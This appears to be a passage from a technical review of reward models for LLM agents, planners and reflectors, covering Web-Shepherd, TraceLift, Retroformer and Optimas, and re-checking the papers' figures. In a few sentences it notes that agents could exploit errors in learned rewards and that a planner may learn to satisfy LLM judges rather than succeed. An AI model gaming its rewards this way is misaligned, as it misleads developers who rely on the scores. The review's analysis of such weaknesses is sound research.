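iStar also works in conversations, where identical states almost never recur. In SOTOPIA, two models play characters with private goals and GPT-4o rates from 0 to 10 how well a character achieved its goal. On the harder scenarios, adding iStar to GRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues report these as gains of 14% and 48%, but they are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%.

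Training from comparisons still requires a reliable way to judge which attempt was better. If every attempt fails outright, there are no pairs to learn from.

### Turning a web task into a checklist

Web-Shepherd is a reward model for agents that use a browser. It scores a proposed action before the agent carries it out, so the agent can choose among five actions without trying all five.

To build the training data, Kim and colleagues trained annotators for three hours and assigned each three or four of 50 websites. The annotators wrote 20 tasks for each site, completed them in a recording tool and wrote code to check the results. Project managers discarded 15% of the data, leaving 851 tasks. GPT-4o then read each task with its recorded solution and wrote a checklist of subgoals, typically three to five. The items are deliberately broad. For example, two separate filters become the single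 item "filtering", so an agent can apply them in any order. Adding more instructions, some from an existing dataset and some written by a model, brought the number of checklists to about 3,600.

The recordings contain only good actions, so Kim and colleagues sampled alternatives from several models at each step and used rules to remove those that would also have worked, such as clicking on a search box before typing in it. This left 30,960 rejected actions and 9,473 human ones. Pairing each rejected action with the human's choice gives about 31,000 preference pairs. Kim and colleagues report 40,000 pairs, but that is the total number of actions, human and rejected.

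Given a new task, Web-Shepherd first writes a checklist. For each proposed action, it reads the checklist, the page, the history and the agent's reasoning, then writes a paragraph of feedback and marks every item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". The score comes from the probabilities of these words. For $L$ items it is

$$r(o,a) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[P_l(\text{Yes}) + 0.5\,P_l(\text{In Progress})\Big]$$

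averaged over five sampled responses. Suppose the checklist for the forum task is to log in, open the discussion and post the comment. If the agent is logging in, the items might contribute 0.95, 0.40 and 0.05, for a score of 0.47. The probabilities carry much more information than the words alone. With a single response and no probabilities, the 8-billion-parameter model ranked the right action first at every step of a task only 14.8% of the time. With five responses and probabilities, it did so 63.7% of the time.

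This score measures how much of the checklist is complete, which can differ from the agent's chance of success. For example, scrolling down to reveal a button doesn't complete any checklist item, and low scores for such useful actions were among the model's three most common errors. The model also misinterpreted the effects of earlier actions, which led the agent to repeat them. Sometimes it generated checklist items for features that a site didn't have.

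### How well the checklist scores work

Kim and colleagues built WebRewardBench to test reward models without running an agent. It has 776 steps from 220 tasks. Each step has one correct action and four incorrect ones, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Most steps come from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks. For the results in the table, every model received a reference checklist.

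| Model | Steps correct, WebArena | Tasks with every step correct, WebArena | Steps correct, new domains in Mind2Web | Tasks with every step correct, new domains in Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.1% | 15.0% | 40.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 53.6% | 15.0% | 51.3% | 11.6% |
| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | 85.5% | 60.0% | 79.1% | 47.1% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 95.7% | 85.0% | 85.9% | 61.2% |

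When the models had to write their own checklists, the larger Web-Shepherd still got every step right on 80% of the WebArena tasks, while GPT-4o fell to 5%. These margins probably overstate the difference in judgment. The WebArena part of the benchmark has only 69 steps. Some of the same models also supplied incorrect actions for both the benchmark and the training data, so a trained reward model could partly be recognizing those models' style.

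A test with working agents avoids this problem. On the 165 tasks of WebArena-lite, the agent sampled 20 responses at each step, took the five most frequent actions as candidates and executed the highest-scoring one.

| Source of the scores | Success with GPT-4o-mini as the agent | Success with GPT-4o as the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None, no search | 23.64% | 31.52% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 15.75% | Not tested |
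| GPT-4o-mini, with checklist | 24.24% | 26.67% |
| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | 32.12% | 36.97% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 34.55% | 39.39% |

In *WEB-SHEPHERD*, the gain over GPT-4o-mini with a checklist as the scorer is 10.3 points. The paper's summary gives this gain as 10.9 points, at a tenth of the cost, but 10.9 is the gain over an agent with no search. With 165 tasks, the standard error of such a difference is about 5 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

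The cost figure is for the smaller model, which gained 8.5 points over no search. Kim and colleagues put its cost at $4.67 per 1,000 instances, against $43.57 for GPT-4o-mini. But their average of 81,287 input and 1,953 output tokens per instance comes to about $13.40 per 1,000 instances at GPT-4o-mini's launch prices of 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens. The saving may therefore be closer to threefold.

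Pairing each human action with four rejected actions instead of one raised the agent's success rate from 24.85% to 32.12%. A version trained on the same data with the Bradley–Terry loss did worse, especially on WebArena, because it made little use of the checklist. Kim and colleagues did not use the scores for reinforcement learning, which would give an agent much more opportunity to exploit errors in them.

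### Prompted judges and per-step rubrics

In these tests, GPT-4o-mini served as a prompted judge, a general-purpose model that follows scoring instructions without being trained to score. Such a judge needs no labels, but without a checklist it picked the right WebArena action 5.8% of the time, far below chance, perhaps because it rated actions from 1 to 5 and gave many the same score. Adding the checklist raised this to 39.1%. Specific criteria help a judge, and a rubric is a written set of such criteria.

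A fixed rubric can become outdated. For example, "Did the agent search?" stops separating good attempts from bad ones once the agent always searches. *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a rubric model alongside the agent. At each step, this model reads the history and the action, writes three criteria and scores the action on each from −1 to 1. The average is the step score $s_t$. The criteria for an early search might include whether it targets the right person, while those for a final answer might include whether evidence supports it.

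The rubric model first learns from criteria and scores written by GPT-5.4 for attempts by the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Tian and colleagues chose a weak agent on purpose, because a nearly perfect one would have supplied too few mistakes. The rubric model then trains on the agent's new attempts by minimizing

$$\Big(\sum_t s_t - R(\tau)\Big)^2$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the outcome reward, either 0 or 1. A penalty keeps the wording of the criteria close to the original, since the model could otherwise lower the loss with meaningless text. ARCO thus still needs an outcome reward.

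ARCO had the highest accuracy in all six combinations of two agents, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and three sets of questions that require several searches. It led the best alternative by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The consistency of this lead is convincing, although each test had only 500 questions, too few for any one result to be convincing by itself. With the larger agent on HotpotQA, accuracy was 42.8%, falling to 39.8% without written criteria and 38.0% with the same three criteria at every step. No ablation froze the rubric model during training, so it is unclear how much its updates contributed.

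Many ways of dividing credit among the steps satisfy the loss. Scores of 0, 0 and 1 fit a successful attempt as well as scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. In practice, the last step's score carried most of the information. Between a random successful attempt and a random failed one, the successful attempt's final answer had the higher score 82% to 87% of the time. Its search steps had the higher score 58% to 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. Early steps are harder to judge because so much can still happen, but they are the steps where an agent most needs a finer score.

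*ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a shared memory of criteria. A language model compares good and bad attempts and proposes criteria for search behavior. A criterion enters the memory only if it separates the attempts and agrees with whether their answers are correct. The method periodically merges similar criteria and removes those that stop meeting either condition. An external judge then compares pairs of whole attempts on two criteria at a time, so ARBOR rewards good process without assigning credit to individual steps.

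ARBOR raised average accuracy over GRPO by 4.0, 4.2 and 2.0 points for agents with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. It gave different rewards within 32% to 42% of the groups that would otherwise have provided no training signal. Fixed rubrics for each question were much less reliable, and the largest agent trained with them scored 4.1 points lower than with GRPO. A language model judged the answers in these comparisons. When answers were scored by exact match, ARBOR's gains over GRPO were 1.5 to 2.0 points.

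### Three reward models on nine tasks

The methods so far use different agents, data and benchmarks, but *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of reward model under the same conditions. The explicit model learned values from search trees that branch off the agent's attempts. The implicit model learned log-probability ratios from 16 complete attempts per task. The judge was a prompted language model with no further training. All three had 8 billion parameters.

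The two trained models learned from WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. Each method then picked the best of five attempts by an agent that had no training on any of the tasks. The scores are success rates or average progress, in percent. The overall average gives more weight to larger test sets.

| Task | One attempt, no reward model | Explicit | Implicit | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 57.8 | 62.4 | 60.5 | 55.6 |
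| ALFWorld | 51.1 | 67.7 | 61.8 | 59.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 48.5 | 50.1 | 35.4 | 29.3 |
| BabyAI | 52.1 | 70.6 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| Jericho (text adventures) | 22.5 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 20.3 |
| PDDL (planning puzzles) | 37.7 | 33.3 | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| Maze | 52.0 | 80.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| Tool queries | 76.1 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| Tool operations | 41.6 | 43.9 | 38.8 | 41.9 |
| Overall | 52.7 | 61.5 | 54.7 | 52.1 |

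The explicit model gained 8.8 points overall and beat the single-attempt baseline on every task except PDDL. The judge did slightly worse than the baseline overall, although it came first on tool queries, where tasks are simpler. The baseline always takes the most probable action, whereas the five attempts are sampled randomly, which can make each of them worse. This may explain why the implicit model and the judge did so much worse than the baseline on ScienceWorld. Comparing the results with a random choice among the five attempts would have shown how much the reward models contributed.

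Implicit scores did much better with an agent that had been fine-tuned on the three training tasks. On ALFWorld, both trained reward models then reached 94.8%, compared with 71.6% for a single attempt and 64.9% for the judge. The implicit model therefore seems to be weak on unfamiliar tasks and agents. iStar largely avoids that situation by retraining its reward model on each new batch of attempts.

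The explicit model also helped agents whose attempts were not in its training data. It raised the overall score of a 70-billion-parameter agent from 62.4 to 74.9, and that of a 1-billion-parameter agent from 16.3 to 19.2. Xia and colleagues call the larger agent's gain weak-to-strong generalization, because experience from a small agent improved a large one. With a 14-billion-parameter agent from a different model family, the overall score rose by 7.2 points, but the score on tool queries dropped from 80.0 to 48.3. Because averages can hide serious failures like this, developers should test a reward model on each type of task before using it with a new agent.

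### What each source of labels costs

Choosing a source means trading preparation against the cost of each score.

| Source of labels | Preparation | Cost in use | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, as in InversePRM | 10,000 demonstrations and a similar number of agent attempts | One small reward model | Only for choosing the final version |
| Comparisons, as in iStar | None beyond the attempts used for training | A second model, trained alongside the agent | Needed, or a judge in its place |
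| Checklists, as in Web-Shepherd | 851 recorded tasks and about 16 GPU-hours of training | About $5 per 1,000 instances for the smaller model | Not needed |
| A prompted judge | A prompt | Roughly $13 to $44 per 1,000 instances with GPT-4o-mini | Not needed |
| Per-step rubrics, as in ARCO | Criteria and scores from a strong model for attempts at 2,000 questions per dataset | A written rubric for every training step | Needed |
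| Search trees, as in AgentRM | An environment that developers can reset, and about 48,000 labeled states | One reward model | Needed |

Smaller search trees can still be useful. With about 4,000 labeled states, Xia and colleagues' explicit model already scored 57.6 overall, more than the implicit model or the judge. If attempts are easy to run and their results easy to check, comparisons add the least work. For live websites, Web-Shepherd's recordings are the better choice, because people complete each training task only once and the resulting model also improved agents on WebArena's sites, which were not in its training data.

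## Rewarding planners and reflectors separately

Step scores measure how well an agent acts in its environment, but a planner or reflector may never act there. It writes text for another component to read, and the text is useful only if that component then does better. Most methods for training planners and reflectors therefore score the text by how it affects later performance.

Suppose an executor completes the mug task 40% of the time without a plan. A plan that reminds it to heat the mug raises this to 70%, an uplift of +0.30, and a plan that sends it to the fridge first lowers it to 25%, an uplift of −0.15. Success rate alone would be misleading for comparing plans across tasks. If the executor completes an easier task 95% of the time unaided, a useless plan for that task has a success rate of 0.95 and an uplift of zero.

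### Measuring what a plan changes

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, build a reward on this difference. Their method, TraceLift, trains a planner to write reasoning for problems in programming and mathematics. A frozen executor, meaning a model whose weights stay fixed, reads the problem and the reasoning and writes the program or answer. An automatic check then marks the result. For a problem $P$ and a plan $R$, the uplift is

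$$u(P,R) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} V\big(E_k(P,R)\big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} V\big(E_k(P,\varnothing)\big)$$

Here $E_k$ is the executor's $k$-th output, $V$ is 1 if that output passes the check and 0 if it fails, and $\varnothing$ means no plan. The main experiments use $K=3$. The planner's reward combines the uplift with a quality score $q$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{R}(P,R) = 0.5\,V\big(E(P,R)\big) + 0.5\,q(P,R)\,u(P,R)$$

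The quality score comes from a separate reward model. To train it, Han and colleagues collected 6,000 problems with sound reasoning and had a language model insert specific errors, such as a missing edge case or a confusion of units. They also had a model grade every version on five criteria. On unseen mathematics problems, the trained reward model scored the sound version above a flawed one 99% of the time. However, this test used the same kinds of artificial flaws as the training data.

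The next table shows the average reward for four plans when the executor succeeds half the time without one.

| Success with the plan | Quality score | Uplift | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.9 | +0.30 | 0.535 |
| 80% | 0.5 | +0.30 | 0.475 |
| 30% | 0.5 | −0.20 | 0.100 |
| 30% | 0.9 | −0.20 | 0.060 |

Higher plan quality increases the reward when the plan helps the executor and reduces it when the plan hurts the executor's performance, so a polished plan that misleads the executor receives the lowest reward. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a plan gives the recursive definition of the Fibonacci numbers. The definition is mathematically correct, but an executor that follows it literally writes a program too slow to pass the tests.

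Without the quality score, GRPO would favor the same plans whether the reward was uplift or plain success. The two differ only by the success rate without a plan, which is the same for all the plans GRPO compares on a problem, and Han and colleagues prove that such a constant cancels. In TraceLift, subtracting that rate matters because it determines whether quality counts for or against the plan.

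The next table compares TraceLift with training on the executor's success alone. Each figure is the share of problems solved over four benchmarks.

| Planner and executor | Code, success only | Code, TraceLift | Mathematics, success only | Mathematics, TraceLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 52.3% | 54.9% | 64.7% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 32.5% | 34.5% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
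| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 65.9% | 68.3% | 71.5% | 72.3% |

TraceLift did better than the success-only reward on all eight benchmarks with all three models, which is good evidence of a real effect. Longer plans don't explain the improvement, since late in training the Qwen2.5 planner averaged 136 tokens per plan with TraceLift and 166 with the success-only reward.

The size of the effect is less certain. In the code experiments with Qwen2.5, removing the uplift and rewarding quality directly gave 51.6%, slightly below the success-only reward. Dropping the separate success term gave 52.7%. Replacing the trained quality model with a prompted judge gave 51.5%, and that judge awarded a perfect score to 95.5% of plans. If quality is always 1, the average reward differs from plain success only by a constant, so this version should have done at least as well as the success-only reward. It scored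 0.7 points lower, which roughly indicates how much results vary by chance. TraceLift's lead of 2.6 points is larger but amounts to only 32 of 1,228 problems.

Accuracy rose from 53.8% with one run on each side to 54.9% with three, then fell to 53.2% with five. The fall is also puzzling, because more runs make the uplift estimate more precise. Han and colleagues suggest that averaging weakens useful contrasts between plans, but chance explains the result equally well. With three runs on each side, a single uplift estimate has a standard error of up to 0.41, while the average uplift late in training was about 0.08.

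### Plans for agents that act over many steps

TraceLift's executor writes one response without interacting with an environment. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for agents in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop. Its method, EAGLET, trains an 8-billion-parameter planner that writes one plan at the start of each task. Two frozen executors from the same base model each attempt the task with and without the plan. One is a novice, and the other has already learned the tasks through GiGPO. Using both guards against crediting a plan when the stronger executor succeeded in spite of it.

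For each executor, the plan earns

$$R = \begin{cases} (1+\alpha)^{\,n-m} & \text{if the task reward is higher with the plan} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $n$ is the number of steps without the plan, $m$ is the number with it, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The planner receives the sum over both executors, plus a small reward for correct formatting. The exponent makes short attempts very valuable, since saving ten steps multiplies the reward by about 6.2.

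This rule discards some information that TraceLift keeps. A plan that turns a success into a failure gets zero reward, the same as a plan that changes nothing. In ALFWorld, a plan also gets zero reward from an executor that already succeeds alone, even if the plan halves the number of steps. Si and colleagues filter out harmful plans before reinforcement learning. The planner first imitates plans written by a stronger model, excluding any that lowered either executor's result.

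With GPT-4.1 as the executor, average success over seen and unseen ALFWorld tasks was 75.5% without a plan, 79.5% when GPT-4.1 planned for itself, and 84.0% with the trained planner. Success was 81.5% when the planner was rewarded only for one executor's task completion, which removes the comparison, the second executor and the bonus for saving steps. Removing only the bonus gave 83.2%, so the comparison and the second executor together account for less than two points.

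### Rewarding complete tool use

Comparing results works only if something can check them. Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, address industrial settings, where few questions come with verified answers. Their agent has a planner that searches the web and runs code, and a summarizer that writes the answer from what the planner found. Their method, RLTR, ignores the answer and asks a judge model whether the tool calls were complete:

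$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma_i(\tau) + R_{\text{repeat}} + R_{\text{error}}$$

Each $\gamma_i$ is 1 if the judge considers the calls in trajectory $\tau$ complete and 0 if it doesn't. The other two terms are penalties for repeated calls and for errors, and an invalid format gets a reward of −1 instead. The planner therefore isn't penalized when the summarizer makes a mistake. But RLTR doesn't measure whether the information helps the summarizer, so it departs from the idea behind TraceLift and EAGLET.

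In the next table, the baseline is a single model trained to plan and answer, with a judge's verdict on the final answer as the reward. The results in the last row come from 855 Chinese questions with reference answers.

| Measure | 1.7 billion parameters, answer reward | 1.7 billion parameters, RLTR | 8 billion parameters, answer reward | 8 billion parameters, RLTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete tool use, normal questions | 62.4% | 70.2% | 69.6% | 82.7% |
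| Complete tool use, hard questions | 37.5% | 45.4% | 44.4% | 54.5% |
| Correct answers | 40.0% | 45.6% | 45.2% | 51.6% |

The completeness gains are hard to interpret because a language model judged completeness in both training and testing, so the planner may have learned to produce what such judges rate highly. The gain in correct answers is stronger evidence, especially because the summarizer was not trained. But the reward does not account for all of that gain, since after supervised training alone, the larger planner with a separate summarizer already scored 44.4%, compared with 41.4% for the combined model. Reinforcement learning then added 7.2 points with RLTR and 3.8 with the answer reward.

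Li and colleagues also argue that completeness is easier to judge than correctness. They labeled 925 trajectories and their answers by hand. The completeness judge agreed with the labels 74.6% of the time and the answer judge 65.3%. The judges' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 84.6% and 76.2%. If these follow the usual formula, the completeness judge correctly accepted about 70% of the sample and correctly rejected only about 5%, while the answer judge correctly rejected about 10%. Accepting every trajectory would have matched the completeness labels at least 70% of the time. The completeness judge seems to have done well mainly by accepting most trajectories, which would make it poor at catching bad plans.

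### Training the plan before the execution

In *WebAnchor*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat an agent's first step as its plan. To see how much this step matters, they took questions that a web research agent answered correctly only some of the time. They fixed either a correct or an incorrect first step and ran eight continuations from it. The success rate was 24 to 31 points lower after an incorrect first step, depending on the benchmark.

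Their method trains the same model in two stages. In the first, a judge scores the plan from 0 to 5 on six criteria, including whether it covers every condition in the question and whether someone could carry it out as written. A language model and human annotators developed these criteria from successful and failed attempts. In this stage, GRPO updates only the plan's tokens. In the second stage, GRPO trains on whole attempts, with a reward of 1 for an exactly correct answer.

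The next table gives results for the 30-billion-parameter agent. BrowseComp questions have answers that are hard to find on the web, and XBench-DeepSearch is a similar test of web research.

| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp, Chinese version | GAIA | XBench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on whole attempts | 44.0% | 46.2% | 75.8% | 71.0% |
| Two stages, outcome reward in both | 43.3% | 47.9% | 74.8% | 72.0% |
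| Two stages, plan criteria first | 46.0% | 48.8% | 76.4% | 75.1% |

The gains over plain GRPO range from 0.6 to 4.1 points. (The text of *WebAnchor* gives the GRPO baseline on BrowseComp as 42.0%, but both of its results tables give 44.0%.) The plan criteria probably account for most of the improvement, because splitting the training without them brought no consistent benefit.

The first stage alone produced the plans that scored best on staying on target and using tools efficiently, but it reached only 42.0% on BrowseComp, below plain GRPO. A plan can satisfy every written criterion without making the agent more successful. TraceLift's uplift term is meant to correct this weakness.

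### Rating advice by the next attempt

A reflector's advice gets a natural test, because the agent tries the same task again. Yao, Heinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Retroformer*, used this to train a 7-billion-parameter reflector for an actor based on GPT-3, whose weights they couldn't change. The procedure has four stages:

1. The actor attempts a task. If it fails, the reflector writes two different reflections on the attempt.
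2. The actor tries again once with each reflection in its prompt.
3. Each reflection $y$ gets the rating $r(y) = G_{i+1} - G_i$, where $G_i$ is the return (total reward) of the failed attempt and $G_{i+1}$ is the return of the retry.
4. A reward model learns to prefer the higher-rated reflection in each pair, and PPO trains the reflector on the reward model's scores.

Before the last stage, the reflector is also trained to imitate positively rated reflections. At test time, it generates several reflections, and the reward model picks one.

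In one example, the actor had to name a spinoff of the television series *Teen Titans*, but it answered with both the original series and the spinoff. The untrained reflector recommended roughly the same searches again, while the trained one pointed out that the answer should include only the spinoff.

The next table compares Retroformer with Reflexion, which uses an untrained reflector. GPT-3 is the actor throughout.

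| Method | HotpotQA | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 34% | 62.7% | 33% |
| Reflexion, one retry | 42% | 76.9% | 35% |
| Retroformer, one retry | 48% | 97.8% | 34% |
| Reflexion, four retries | 50% | 84.3% | 35% |
| Retroformer, four retries | 54% | 100% | 36% |

On ALFWorld, Retroformer had completed 28 more of the 134 tasks than Reflexion after one retry. It was trained on only 523 reflections. On WebShop, the two methods differed by one task in 100, and neither gained much from retrying. Yao and colleagues suggest that shopping requires more exploration and more precise searches than verbal advice can provide.

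### What a retry achieves without advice

Rating a reflection by the change in return can credit it for gains that come from retrying alone. Suppose an actor completes a task half the time and its attempts are independent. After a failure, which has a return of 0, another attempt has an average return of 0.5 even without a reflection. The table shows how this affects the ratings.

| Reflection | Success on the retry | Average change in return | Average difference from a retry without reflection |
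|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 30% | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| Irrelevant | 50% | +0.50 | 0 |
| Helpful | 70% | +0.70 | +0.20 |

The change in return makes even harmful advice look useful. Subtracting the first return can't correct this, because the reflector writes only after failures, so on a task with a reward of 0 or 1 the first return is always 0. The rating needs a different baseline:

$$r(y) = \mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{retry with } y] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{retry without reflection}]$$

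Retries can fix many failures without reflection. In *VRL-Bench* (2026), an agent with no memory of its failures answered 36 of 100 HotpotQA questions correctly on the first trial and 14 of the remaining 64 on further trials. *R$^3$L* (2026) reports that, with a 7-billion-parameter model, retries guided by reflection beat the original attempt 73.9% of the time on ALFWorld and 36.5% on WebShop. These rates include retries that would have done better without reflection, so they don't measure its effect.

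The harm from the missing baseline depends on how training uses the ratings. There is none when training compares two reflections on the same failure, because any baseline cancels. Retroformer's reward model learns from such pairs. These comparisons are still noisy, however. With one retry each, the helpful and irrelevant reflections in the table tie half the time, and the helpful one wins 70% of the rest.

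Selecting reflections with positive ratings, as Retroformer's imitation stage does, is worse. Half of the irrelevant reflections on this task would pass, along with 30% of the harmful ones. This selection also favors advice on easy tasks, where almost any retry succeeds.

In ordinary policy-gradient training on fresh attempts, subtracting a baseline that depends only on the failed attempt makes the updates less noisy without changing their expected value. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) uses GRPO to reward only the tokens of a reflection, and only if the retry succeeds. When a GRPO group consists of several reflections on the same failure, the group's average reward serves as the baseline.

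Yao and colleagues reduced the problem by setting the actor's temperature to zero, so that it always takes its most probable action. In a deterministic environment, a retry with an unchanged prompt should repeat the failure, so the baseline is close to zero. But adding any text to the prompt can change what the actor does, so a better control at temperature zero is a retry with an irrelevant reflection of similar length, perhaps one written for another task.

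Distinguishing a 70% success rate from a 50% baseline by two standard errors requires about 46 retries by the actor with the reflection and 46 without it. That is far too many for each reflection in a training set, but it is manageable for checking whether a trained reflector helps on average, since the retries can be spread over many tasks.

### Training both components together

Retroformer leaves the actor unchanged. Feng, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Retrospective Language Agents via Joint Policy Gradient Optimization*, train both components in a method called RetroAct. Their "planner" also chooses every action, so it combines the roles of planner and executor. Both components first imitate a larger model. Reinforcement learning then rewards the planner with the task's own reward and the reflector with the change in return, as in Retroformer. Each component minimizes

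$$-\mathbb{E}[w R] + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}$$

where $R$ is its reward and $w$ is the ratio of the current model's probability for the text to that of the model that wrote it, clipped to stay near 1. The ratio lets the method reuse old attempts. The second term keeps the component close to the demonstrations, and in one test removing it lowered the average score on the first attempt from 56.5 to 52.7.

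The next table gives results for 7-billion-parameter models. InterCode tests agents that write database queries. Scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, are success rates for ALFWorld and partial credit for the other two benchmarks. RetroAct and Reflexion had ten rounds of attempts and reflections.

| Method | HotpotQA | ALFWorld | InterCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, first attempt | 39.7 | 9.0 | 14.2 |
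| Reflexion, final | 58.5 | 21.6 | 32.2 |
| Planner trained alone, one attempt | 60.7 | 80.6 | 39.4 |
| RetroAct, first attempt | 60.9 | 82.8 | 41.1 |
| RetroAct, final | 71.5 | 97.0 | 54.2 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the two components improve each other during training, but the evidence is weak. First attempts involve no reflection, so they are the fairest test of whether the reflector made the planner better. On those attempts, the differences are at most 2.2 points, or three tasks on ALFWorld. With 13-billion-parameter models, the jointly trained planner scored 58.0 on HotpotQA, compared with 61.9 for the one trained alone.

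Retries with reflection raised the final scores, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from good advice, because the planner trained alone had no retries. Testing that planner for ten rounds with an untrained reflector, and again with irrelevant advice, would separate the effect of retrying from the effect of training the reflector.

An ablation addresses part of this question. With a trained planner and an untrained reflector, first attempts were good but later ones improved less than with RetroAct. With an untrained planner and a trained reflector, the agent started at the level of the base model and never caught up. Training only the planner was more effective than training only the reflector. Feng and colleagues point out that the planner learns the task directly and had more data (693 filtered demonstrations on ALFWorld, compared with 221 for the reflector). They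 recommend training only the reflector when training the planner is impossible or too expensive.

Using one model for both roles barely reduced performance on HotpotQA but reduced it by about 10% on ALFWorld and InterCode, where the planner's commands look very different from ordinary prose. Zhou, Du and Li (2024) had a similar problem in *Reflect-RL*. Their reflector comments on the situation before every action, and when they trained a shared model only on its actions, the reflections became much worse. They therefore froze the reflector and trained a separate policy. They also gave the reflector examples of bad actions, because a reflector that has seen only good decisions may learn to approve of everything.

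### When the partner changes

A score based on uplift depends on the executor as well as the component being scored. Suppose an executor completes the mug task 30% of the time without a plan and 70% with a detailed one. After further training, it succeeds 80% of the time alone, but only 75% with the same plan, which now sends it on an unnecessary detour. The plan's uplift has fallen from +0.40 to −0.05, although the plan is unchanged. Measuring the uplift again would reveal this, but a reward model trained on the old ratings would still score the plan highly.

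Si and colleagues' results suggest that good plans often still work with a different executor. They trained their planner with the first two executors in the next table and tested it with all six. The figures are success rates on unseen ALFWorld tasks.

| Executor | Without a plan | With a plan from EAGLET |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 28.4% | 55.2% |
| The same model after GiGPO training | 88.6% | 91.8% |
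| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 73.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 75.4% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.4% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 90.7% |

Every executor improved, though those that already did well alone generally gained less. These plans are broad outlines of household tasks, and most executors can use them. Advice that depends on one executor's weaknesses would probably transfer less well.

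TraceLift's trained Qwen2.5 planner solved 70.2% of mathematics problems when it had to write the answers itself, without the frozen executor, compared with 65.6% for the planner trained on success alone. This is some further evidence that TraceLift's planner had not simply learned to exploit the executor's habits.

A stronger executor does not make up for a poor planner. In *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark that pairs different planners and executors, performance was about 30% with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the planner, whether the executor was the same model or the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the executor, performance was around 50%.

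When the planner and reflector are trained together, each has to learn while the other is changing. RetroAct reuses old attempts, and its probability ratio corrects for changes in the reflector since it wrote a reflection. But each reflection's rating also depends on the planner that carried out the retry, and RetroAct doesn't correct for changes in the planner. A reflection that helped an early planner find the microwave keeps its high rating even after the planner has learned to find it unaided. Discarding old ratings regularly would limit this error.

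A simpler arrangement is to train one component at a time, freezing the executor while the planner learns and then the planner while the executor learns. At each switch, developers can measure the uplift again by running a fixed set of tasks with and without the plan or advice, which is enough to show whether the component still helps. If the uplift has fallen to zero because the executor now succeeds alone, removing the planner saves compute. If it has turned negative, the old ratings are no longer safe to train on.

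## Giving every component of a larger system its own reward

Training one component while freezing the other is manageable when a system has only a planner and an executor. A larger system may have five components, some without weights to train. A retriever, for example, may have only one setting, the number of passages it returns. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) gives each component its own learned reward, so that developers can improve prompts, models and settings separately without running the whole system for every candidate change. Other methods divide credit among a team of agents by asking a judge or by rerunning the team with one contribution changed.

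### How Optimas builds a local reward

Optimas treats a system as a graph in which each component passes its output to later ones. One of its test systems answers HotpotQA questions with a question rewriter, an information extractor, a retriever, a hint generator and an answer generator. For each component $k$, a local reward function $r_k(x_k, y_k)$ scores the output $y_k$ given the input $x_k$. All the reward functions share one 8-billion-parameter language model that turns the text into a vector. A small output layer, or head, for each component then turns the vector into a score.

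To train a component's reward function, Optimas makes preference pairs in four stages:

1. Run the system up to that component.
2. Sample two candidate outputs from the component.
3. Run the downstream components on each candidate and average the final rewards.
4. Label the candidate with the higher average as preferred, and train the reward function on the pair with the Bradley–Terry loss.

If two rewrites of a question lead to average final scores of 0.7 and 0.4, the reward function learns to score the first higher, even if both read equally well.

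Wu and colleagues call the property they want local–global alignment. For every system input $x$ and any two outputs of component $k$,

$$r_k(x_k, y_k^+) \ge r_k(x_k, y_k^-) \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid x, y_k^+] \ge \mathbb{E}[R \mid x, y_k^-]$$

where $R$ is the final (global) reward and the expectation covers the randomness of the downstream components. In words, whenever the local reward prefers one output, that output must lead to a final result that is at least as good on average.

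This condition only covers how two outputs for the same input are ranked, but a new prompt changes the outputs for many inputs. It might raise the local reward by 3 and the expected final reward by 0.1 on one input, but lower the local reward by 1 and the expected final reward by 0.5 on another. The local reward ranks the outputs correctly on both inputs, yet its average rises by 1 while the average expected final reward falls by 0.2. Wu and colleagues miss this case in their proof that local improvements carry over to the whole system, because they treat a higher average local reward as a higher reward on every input.

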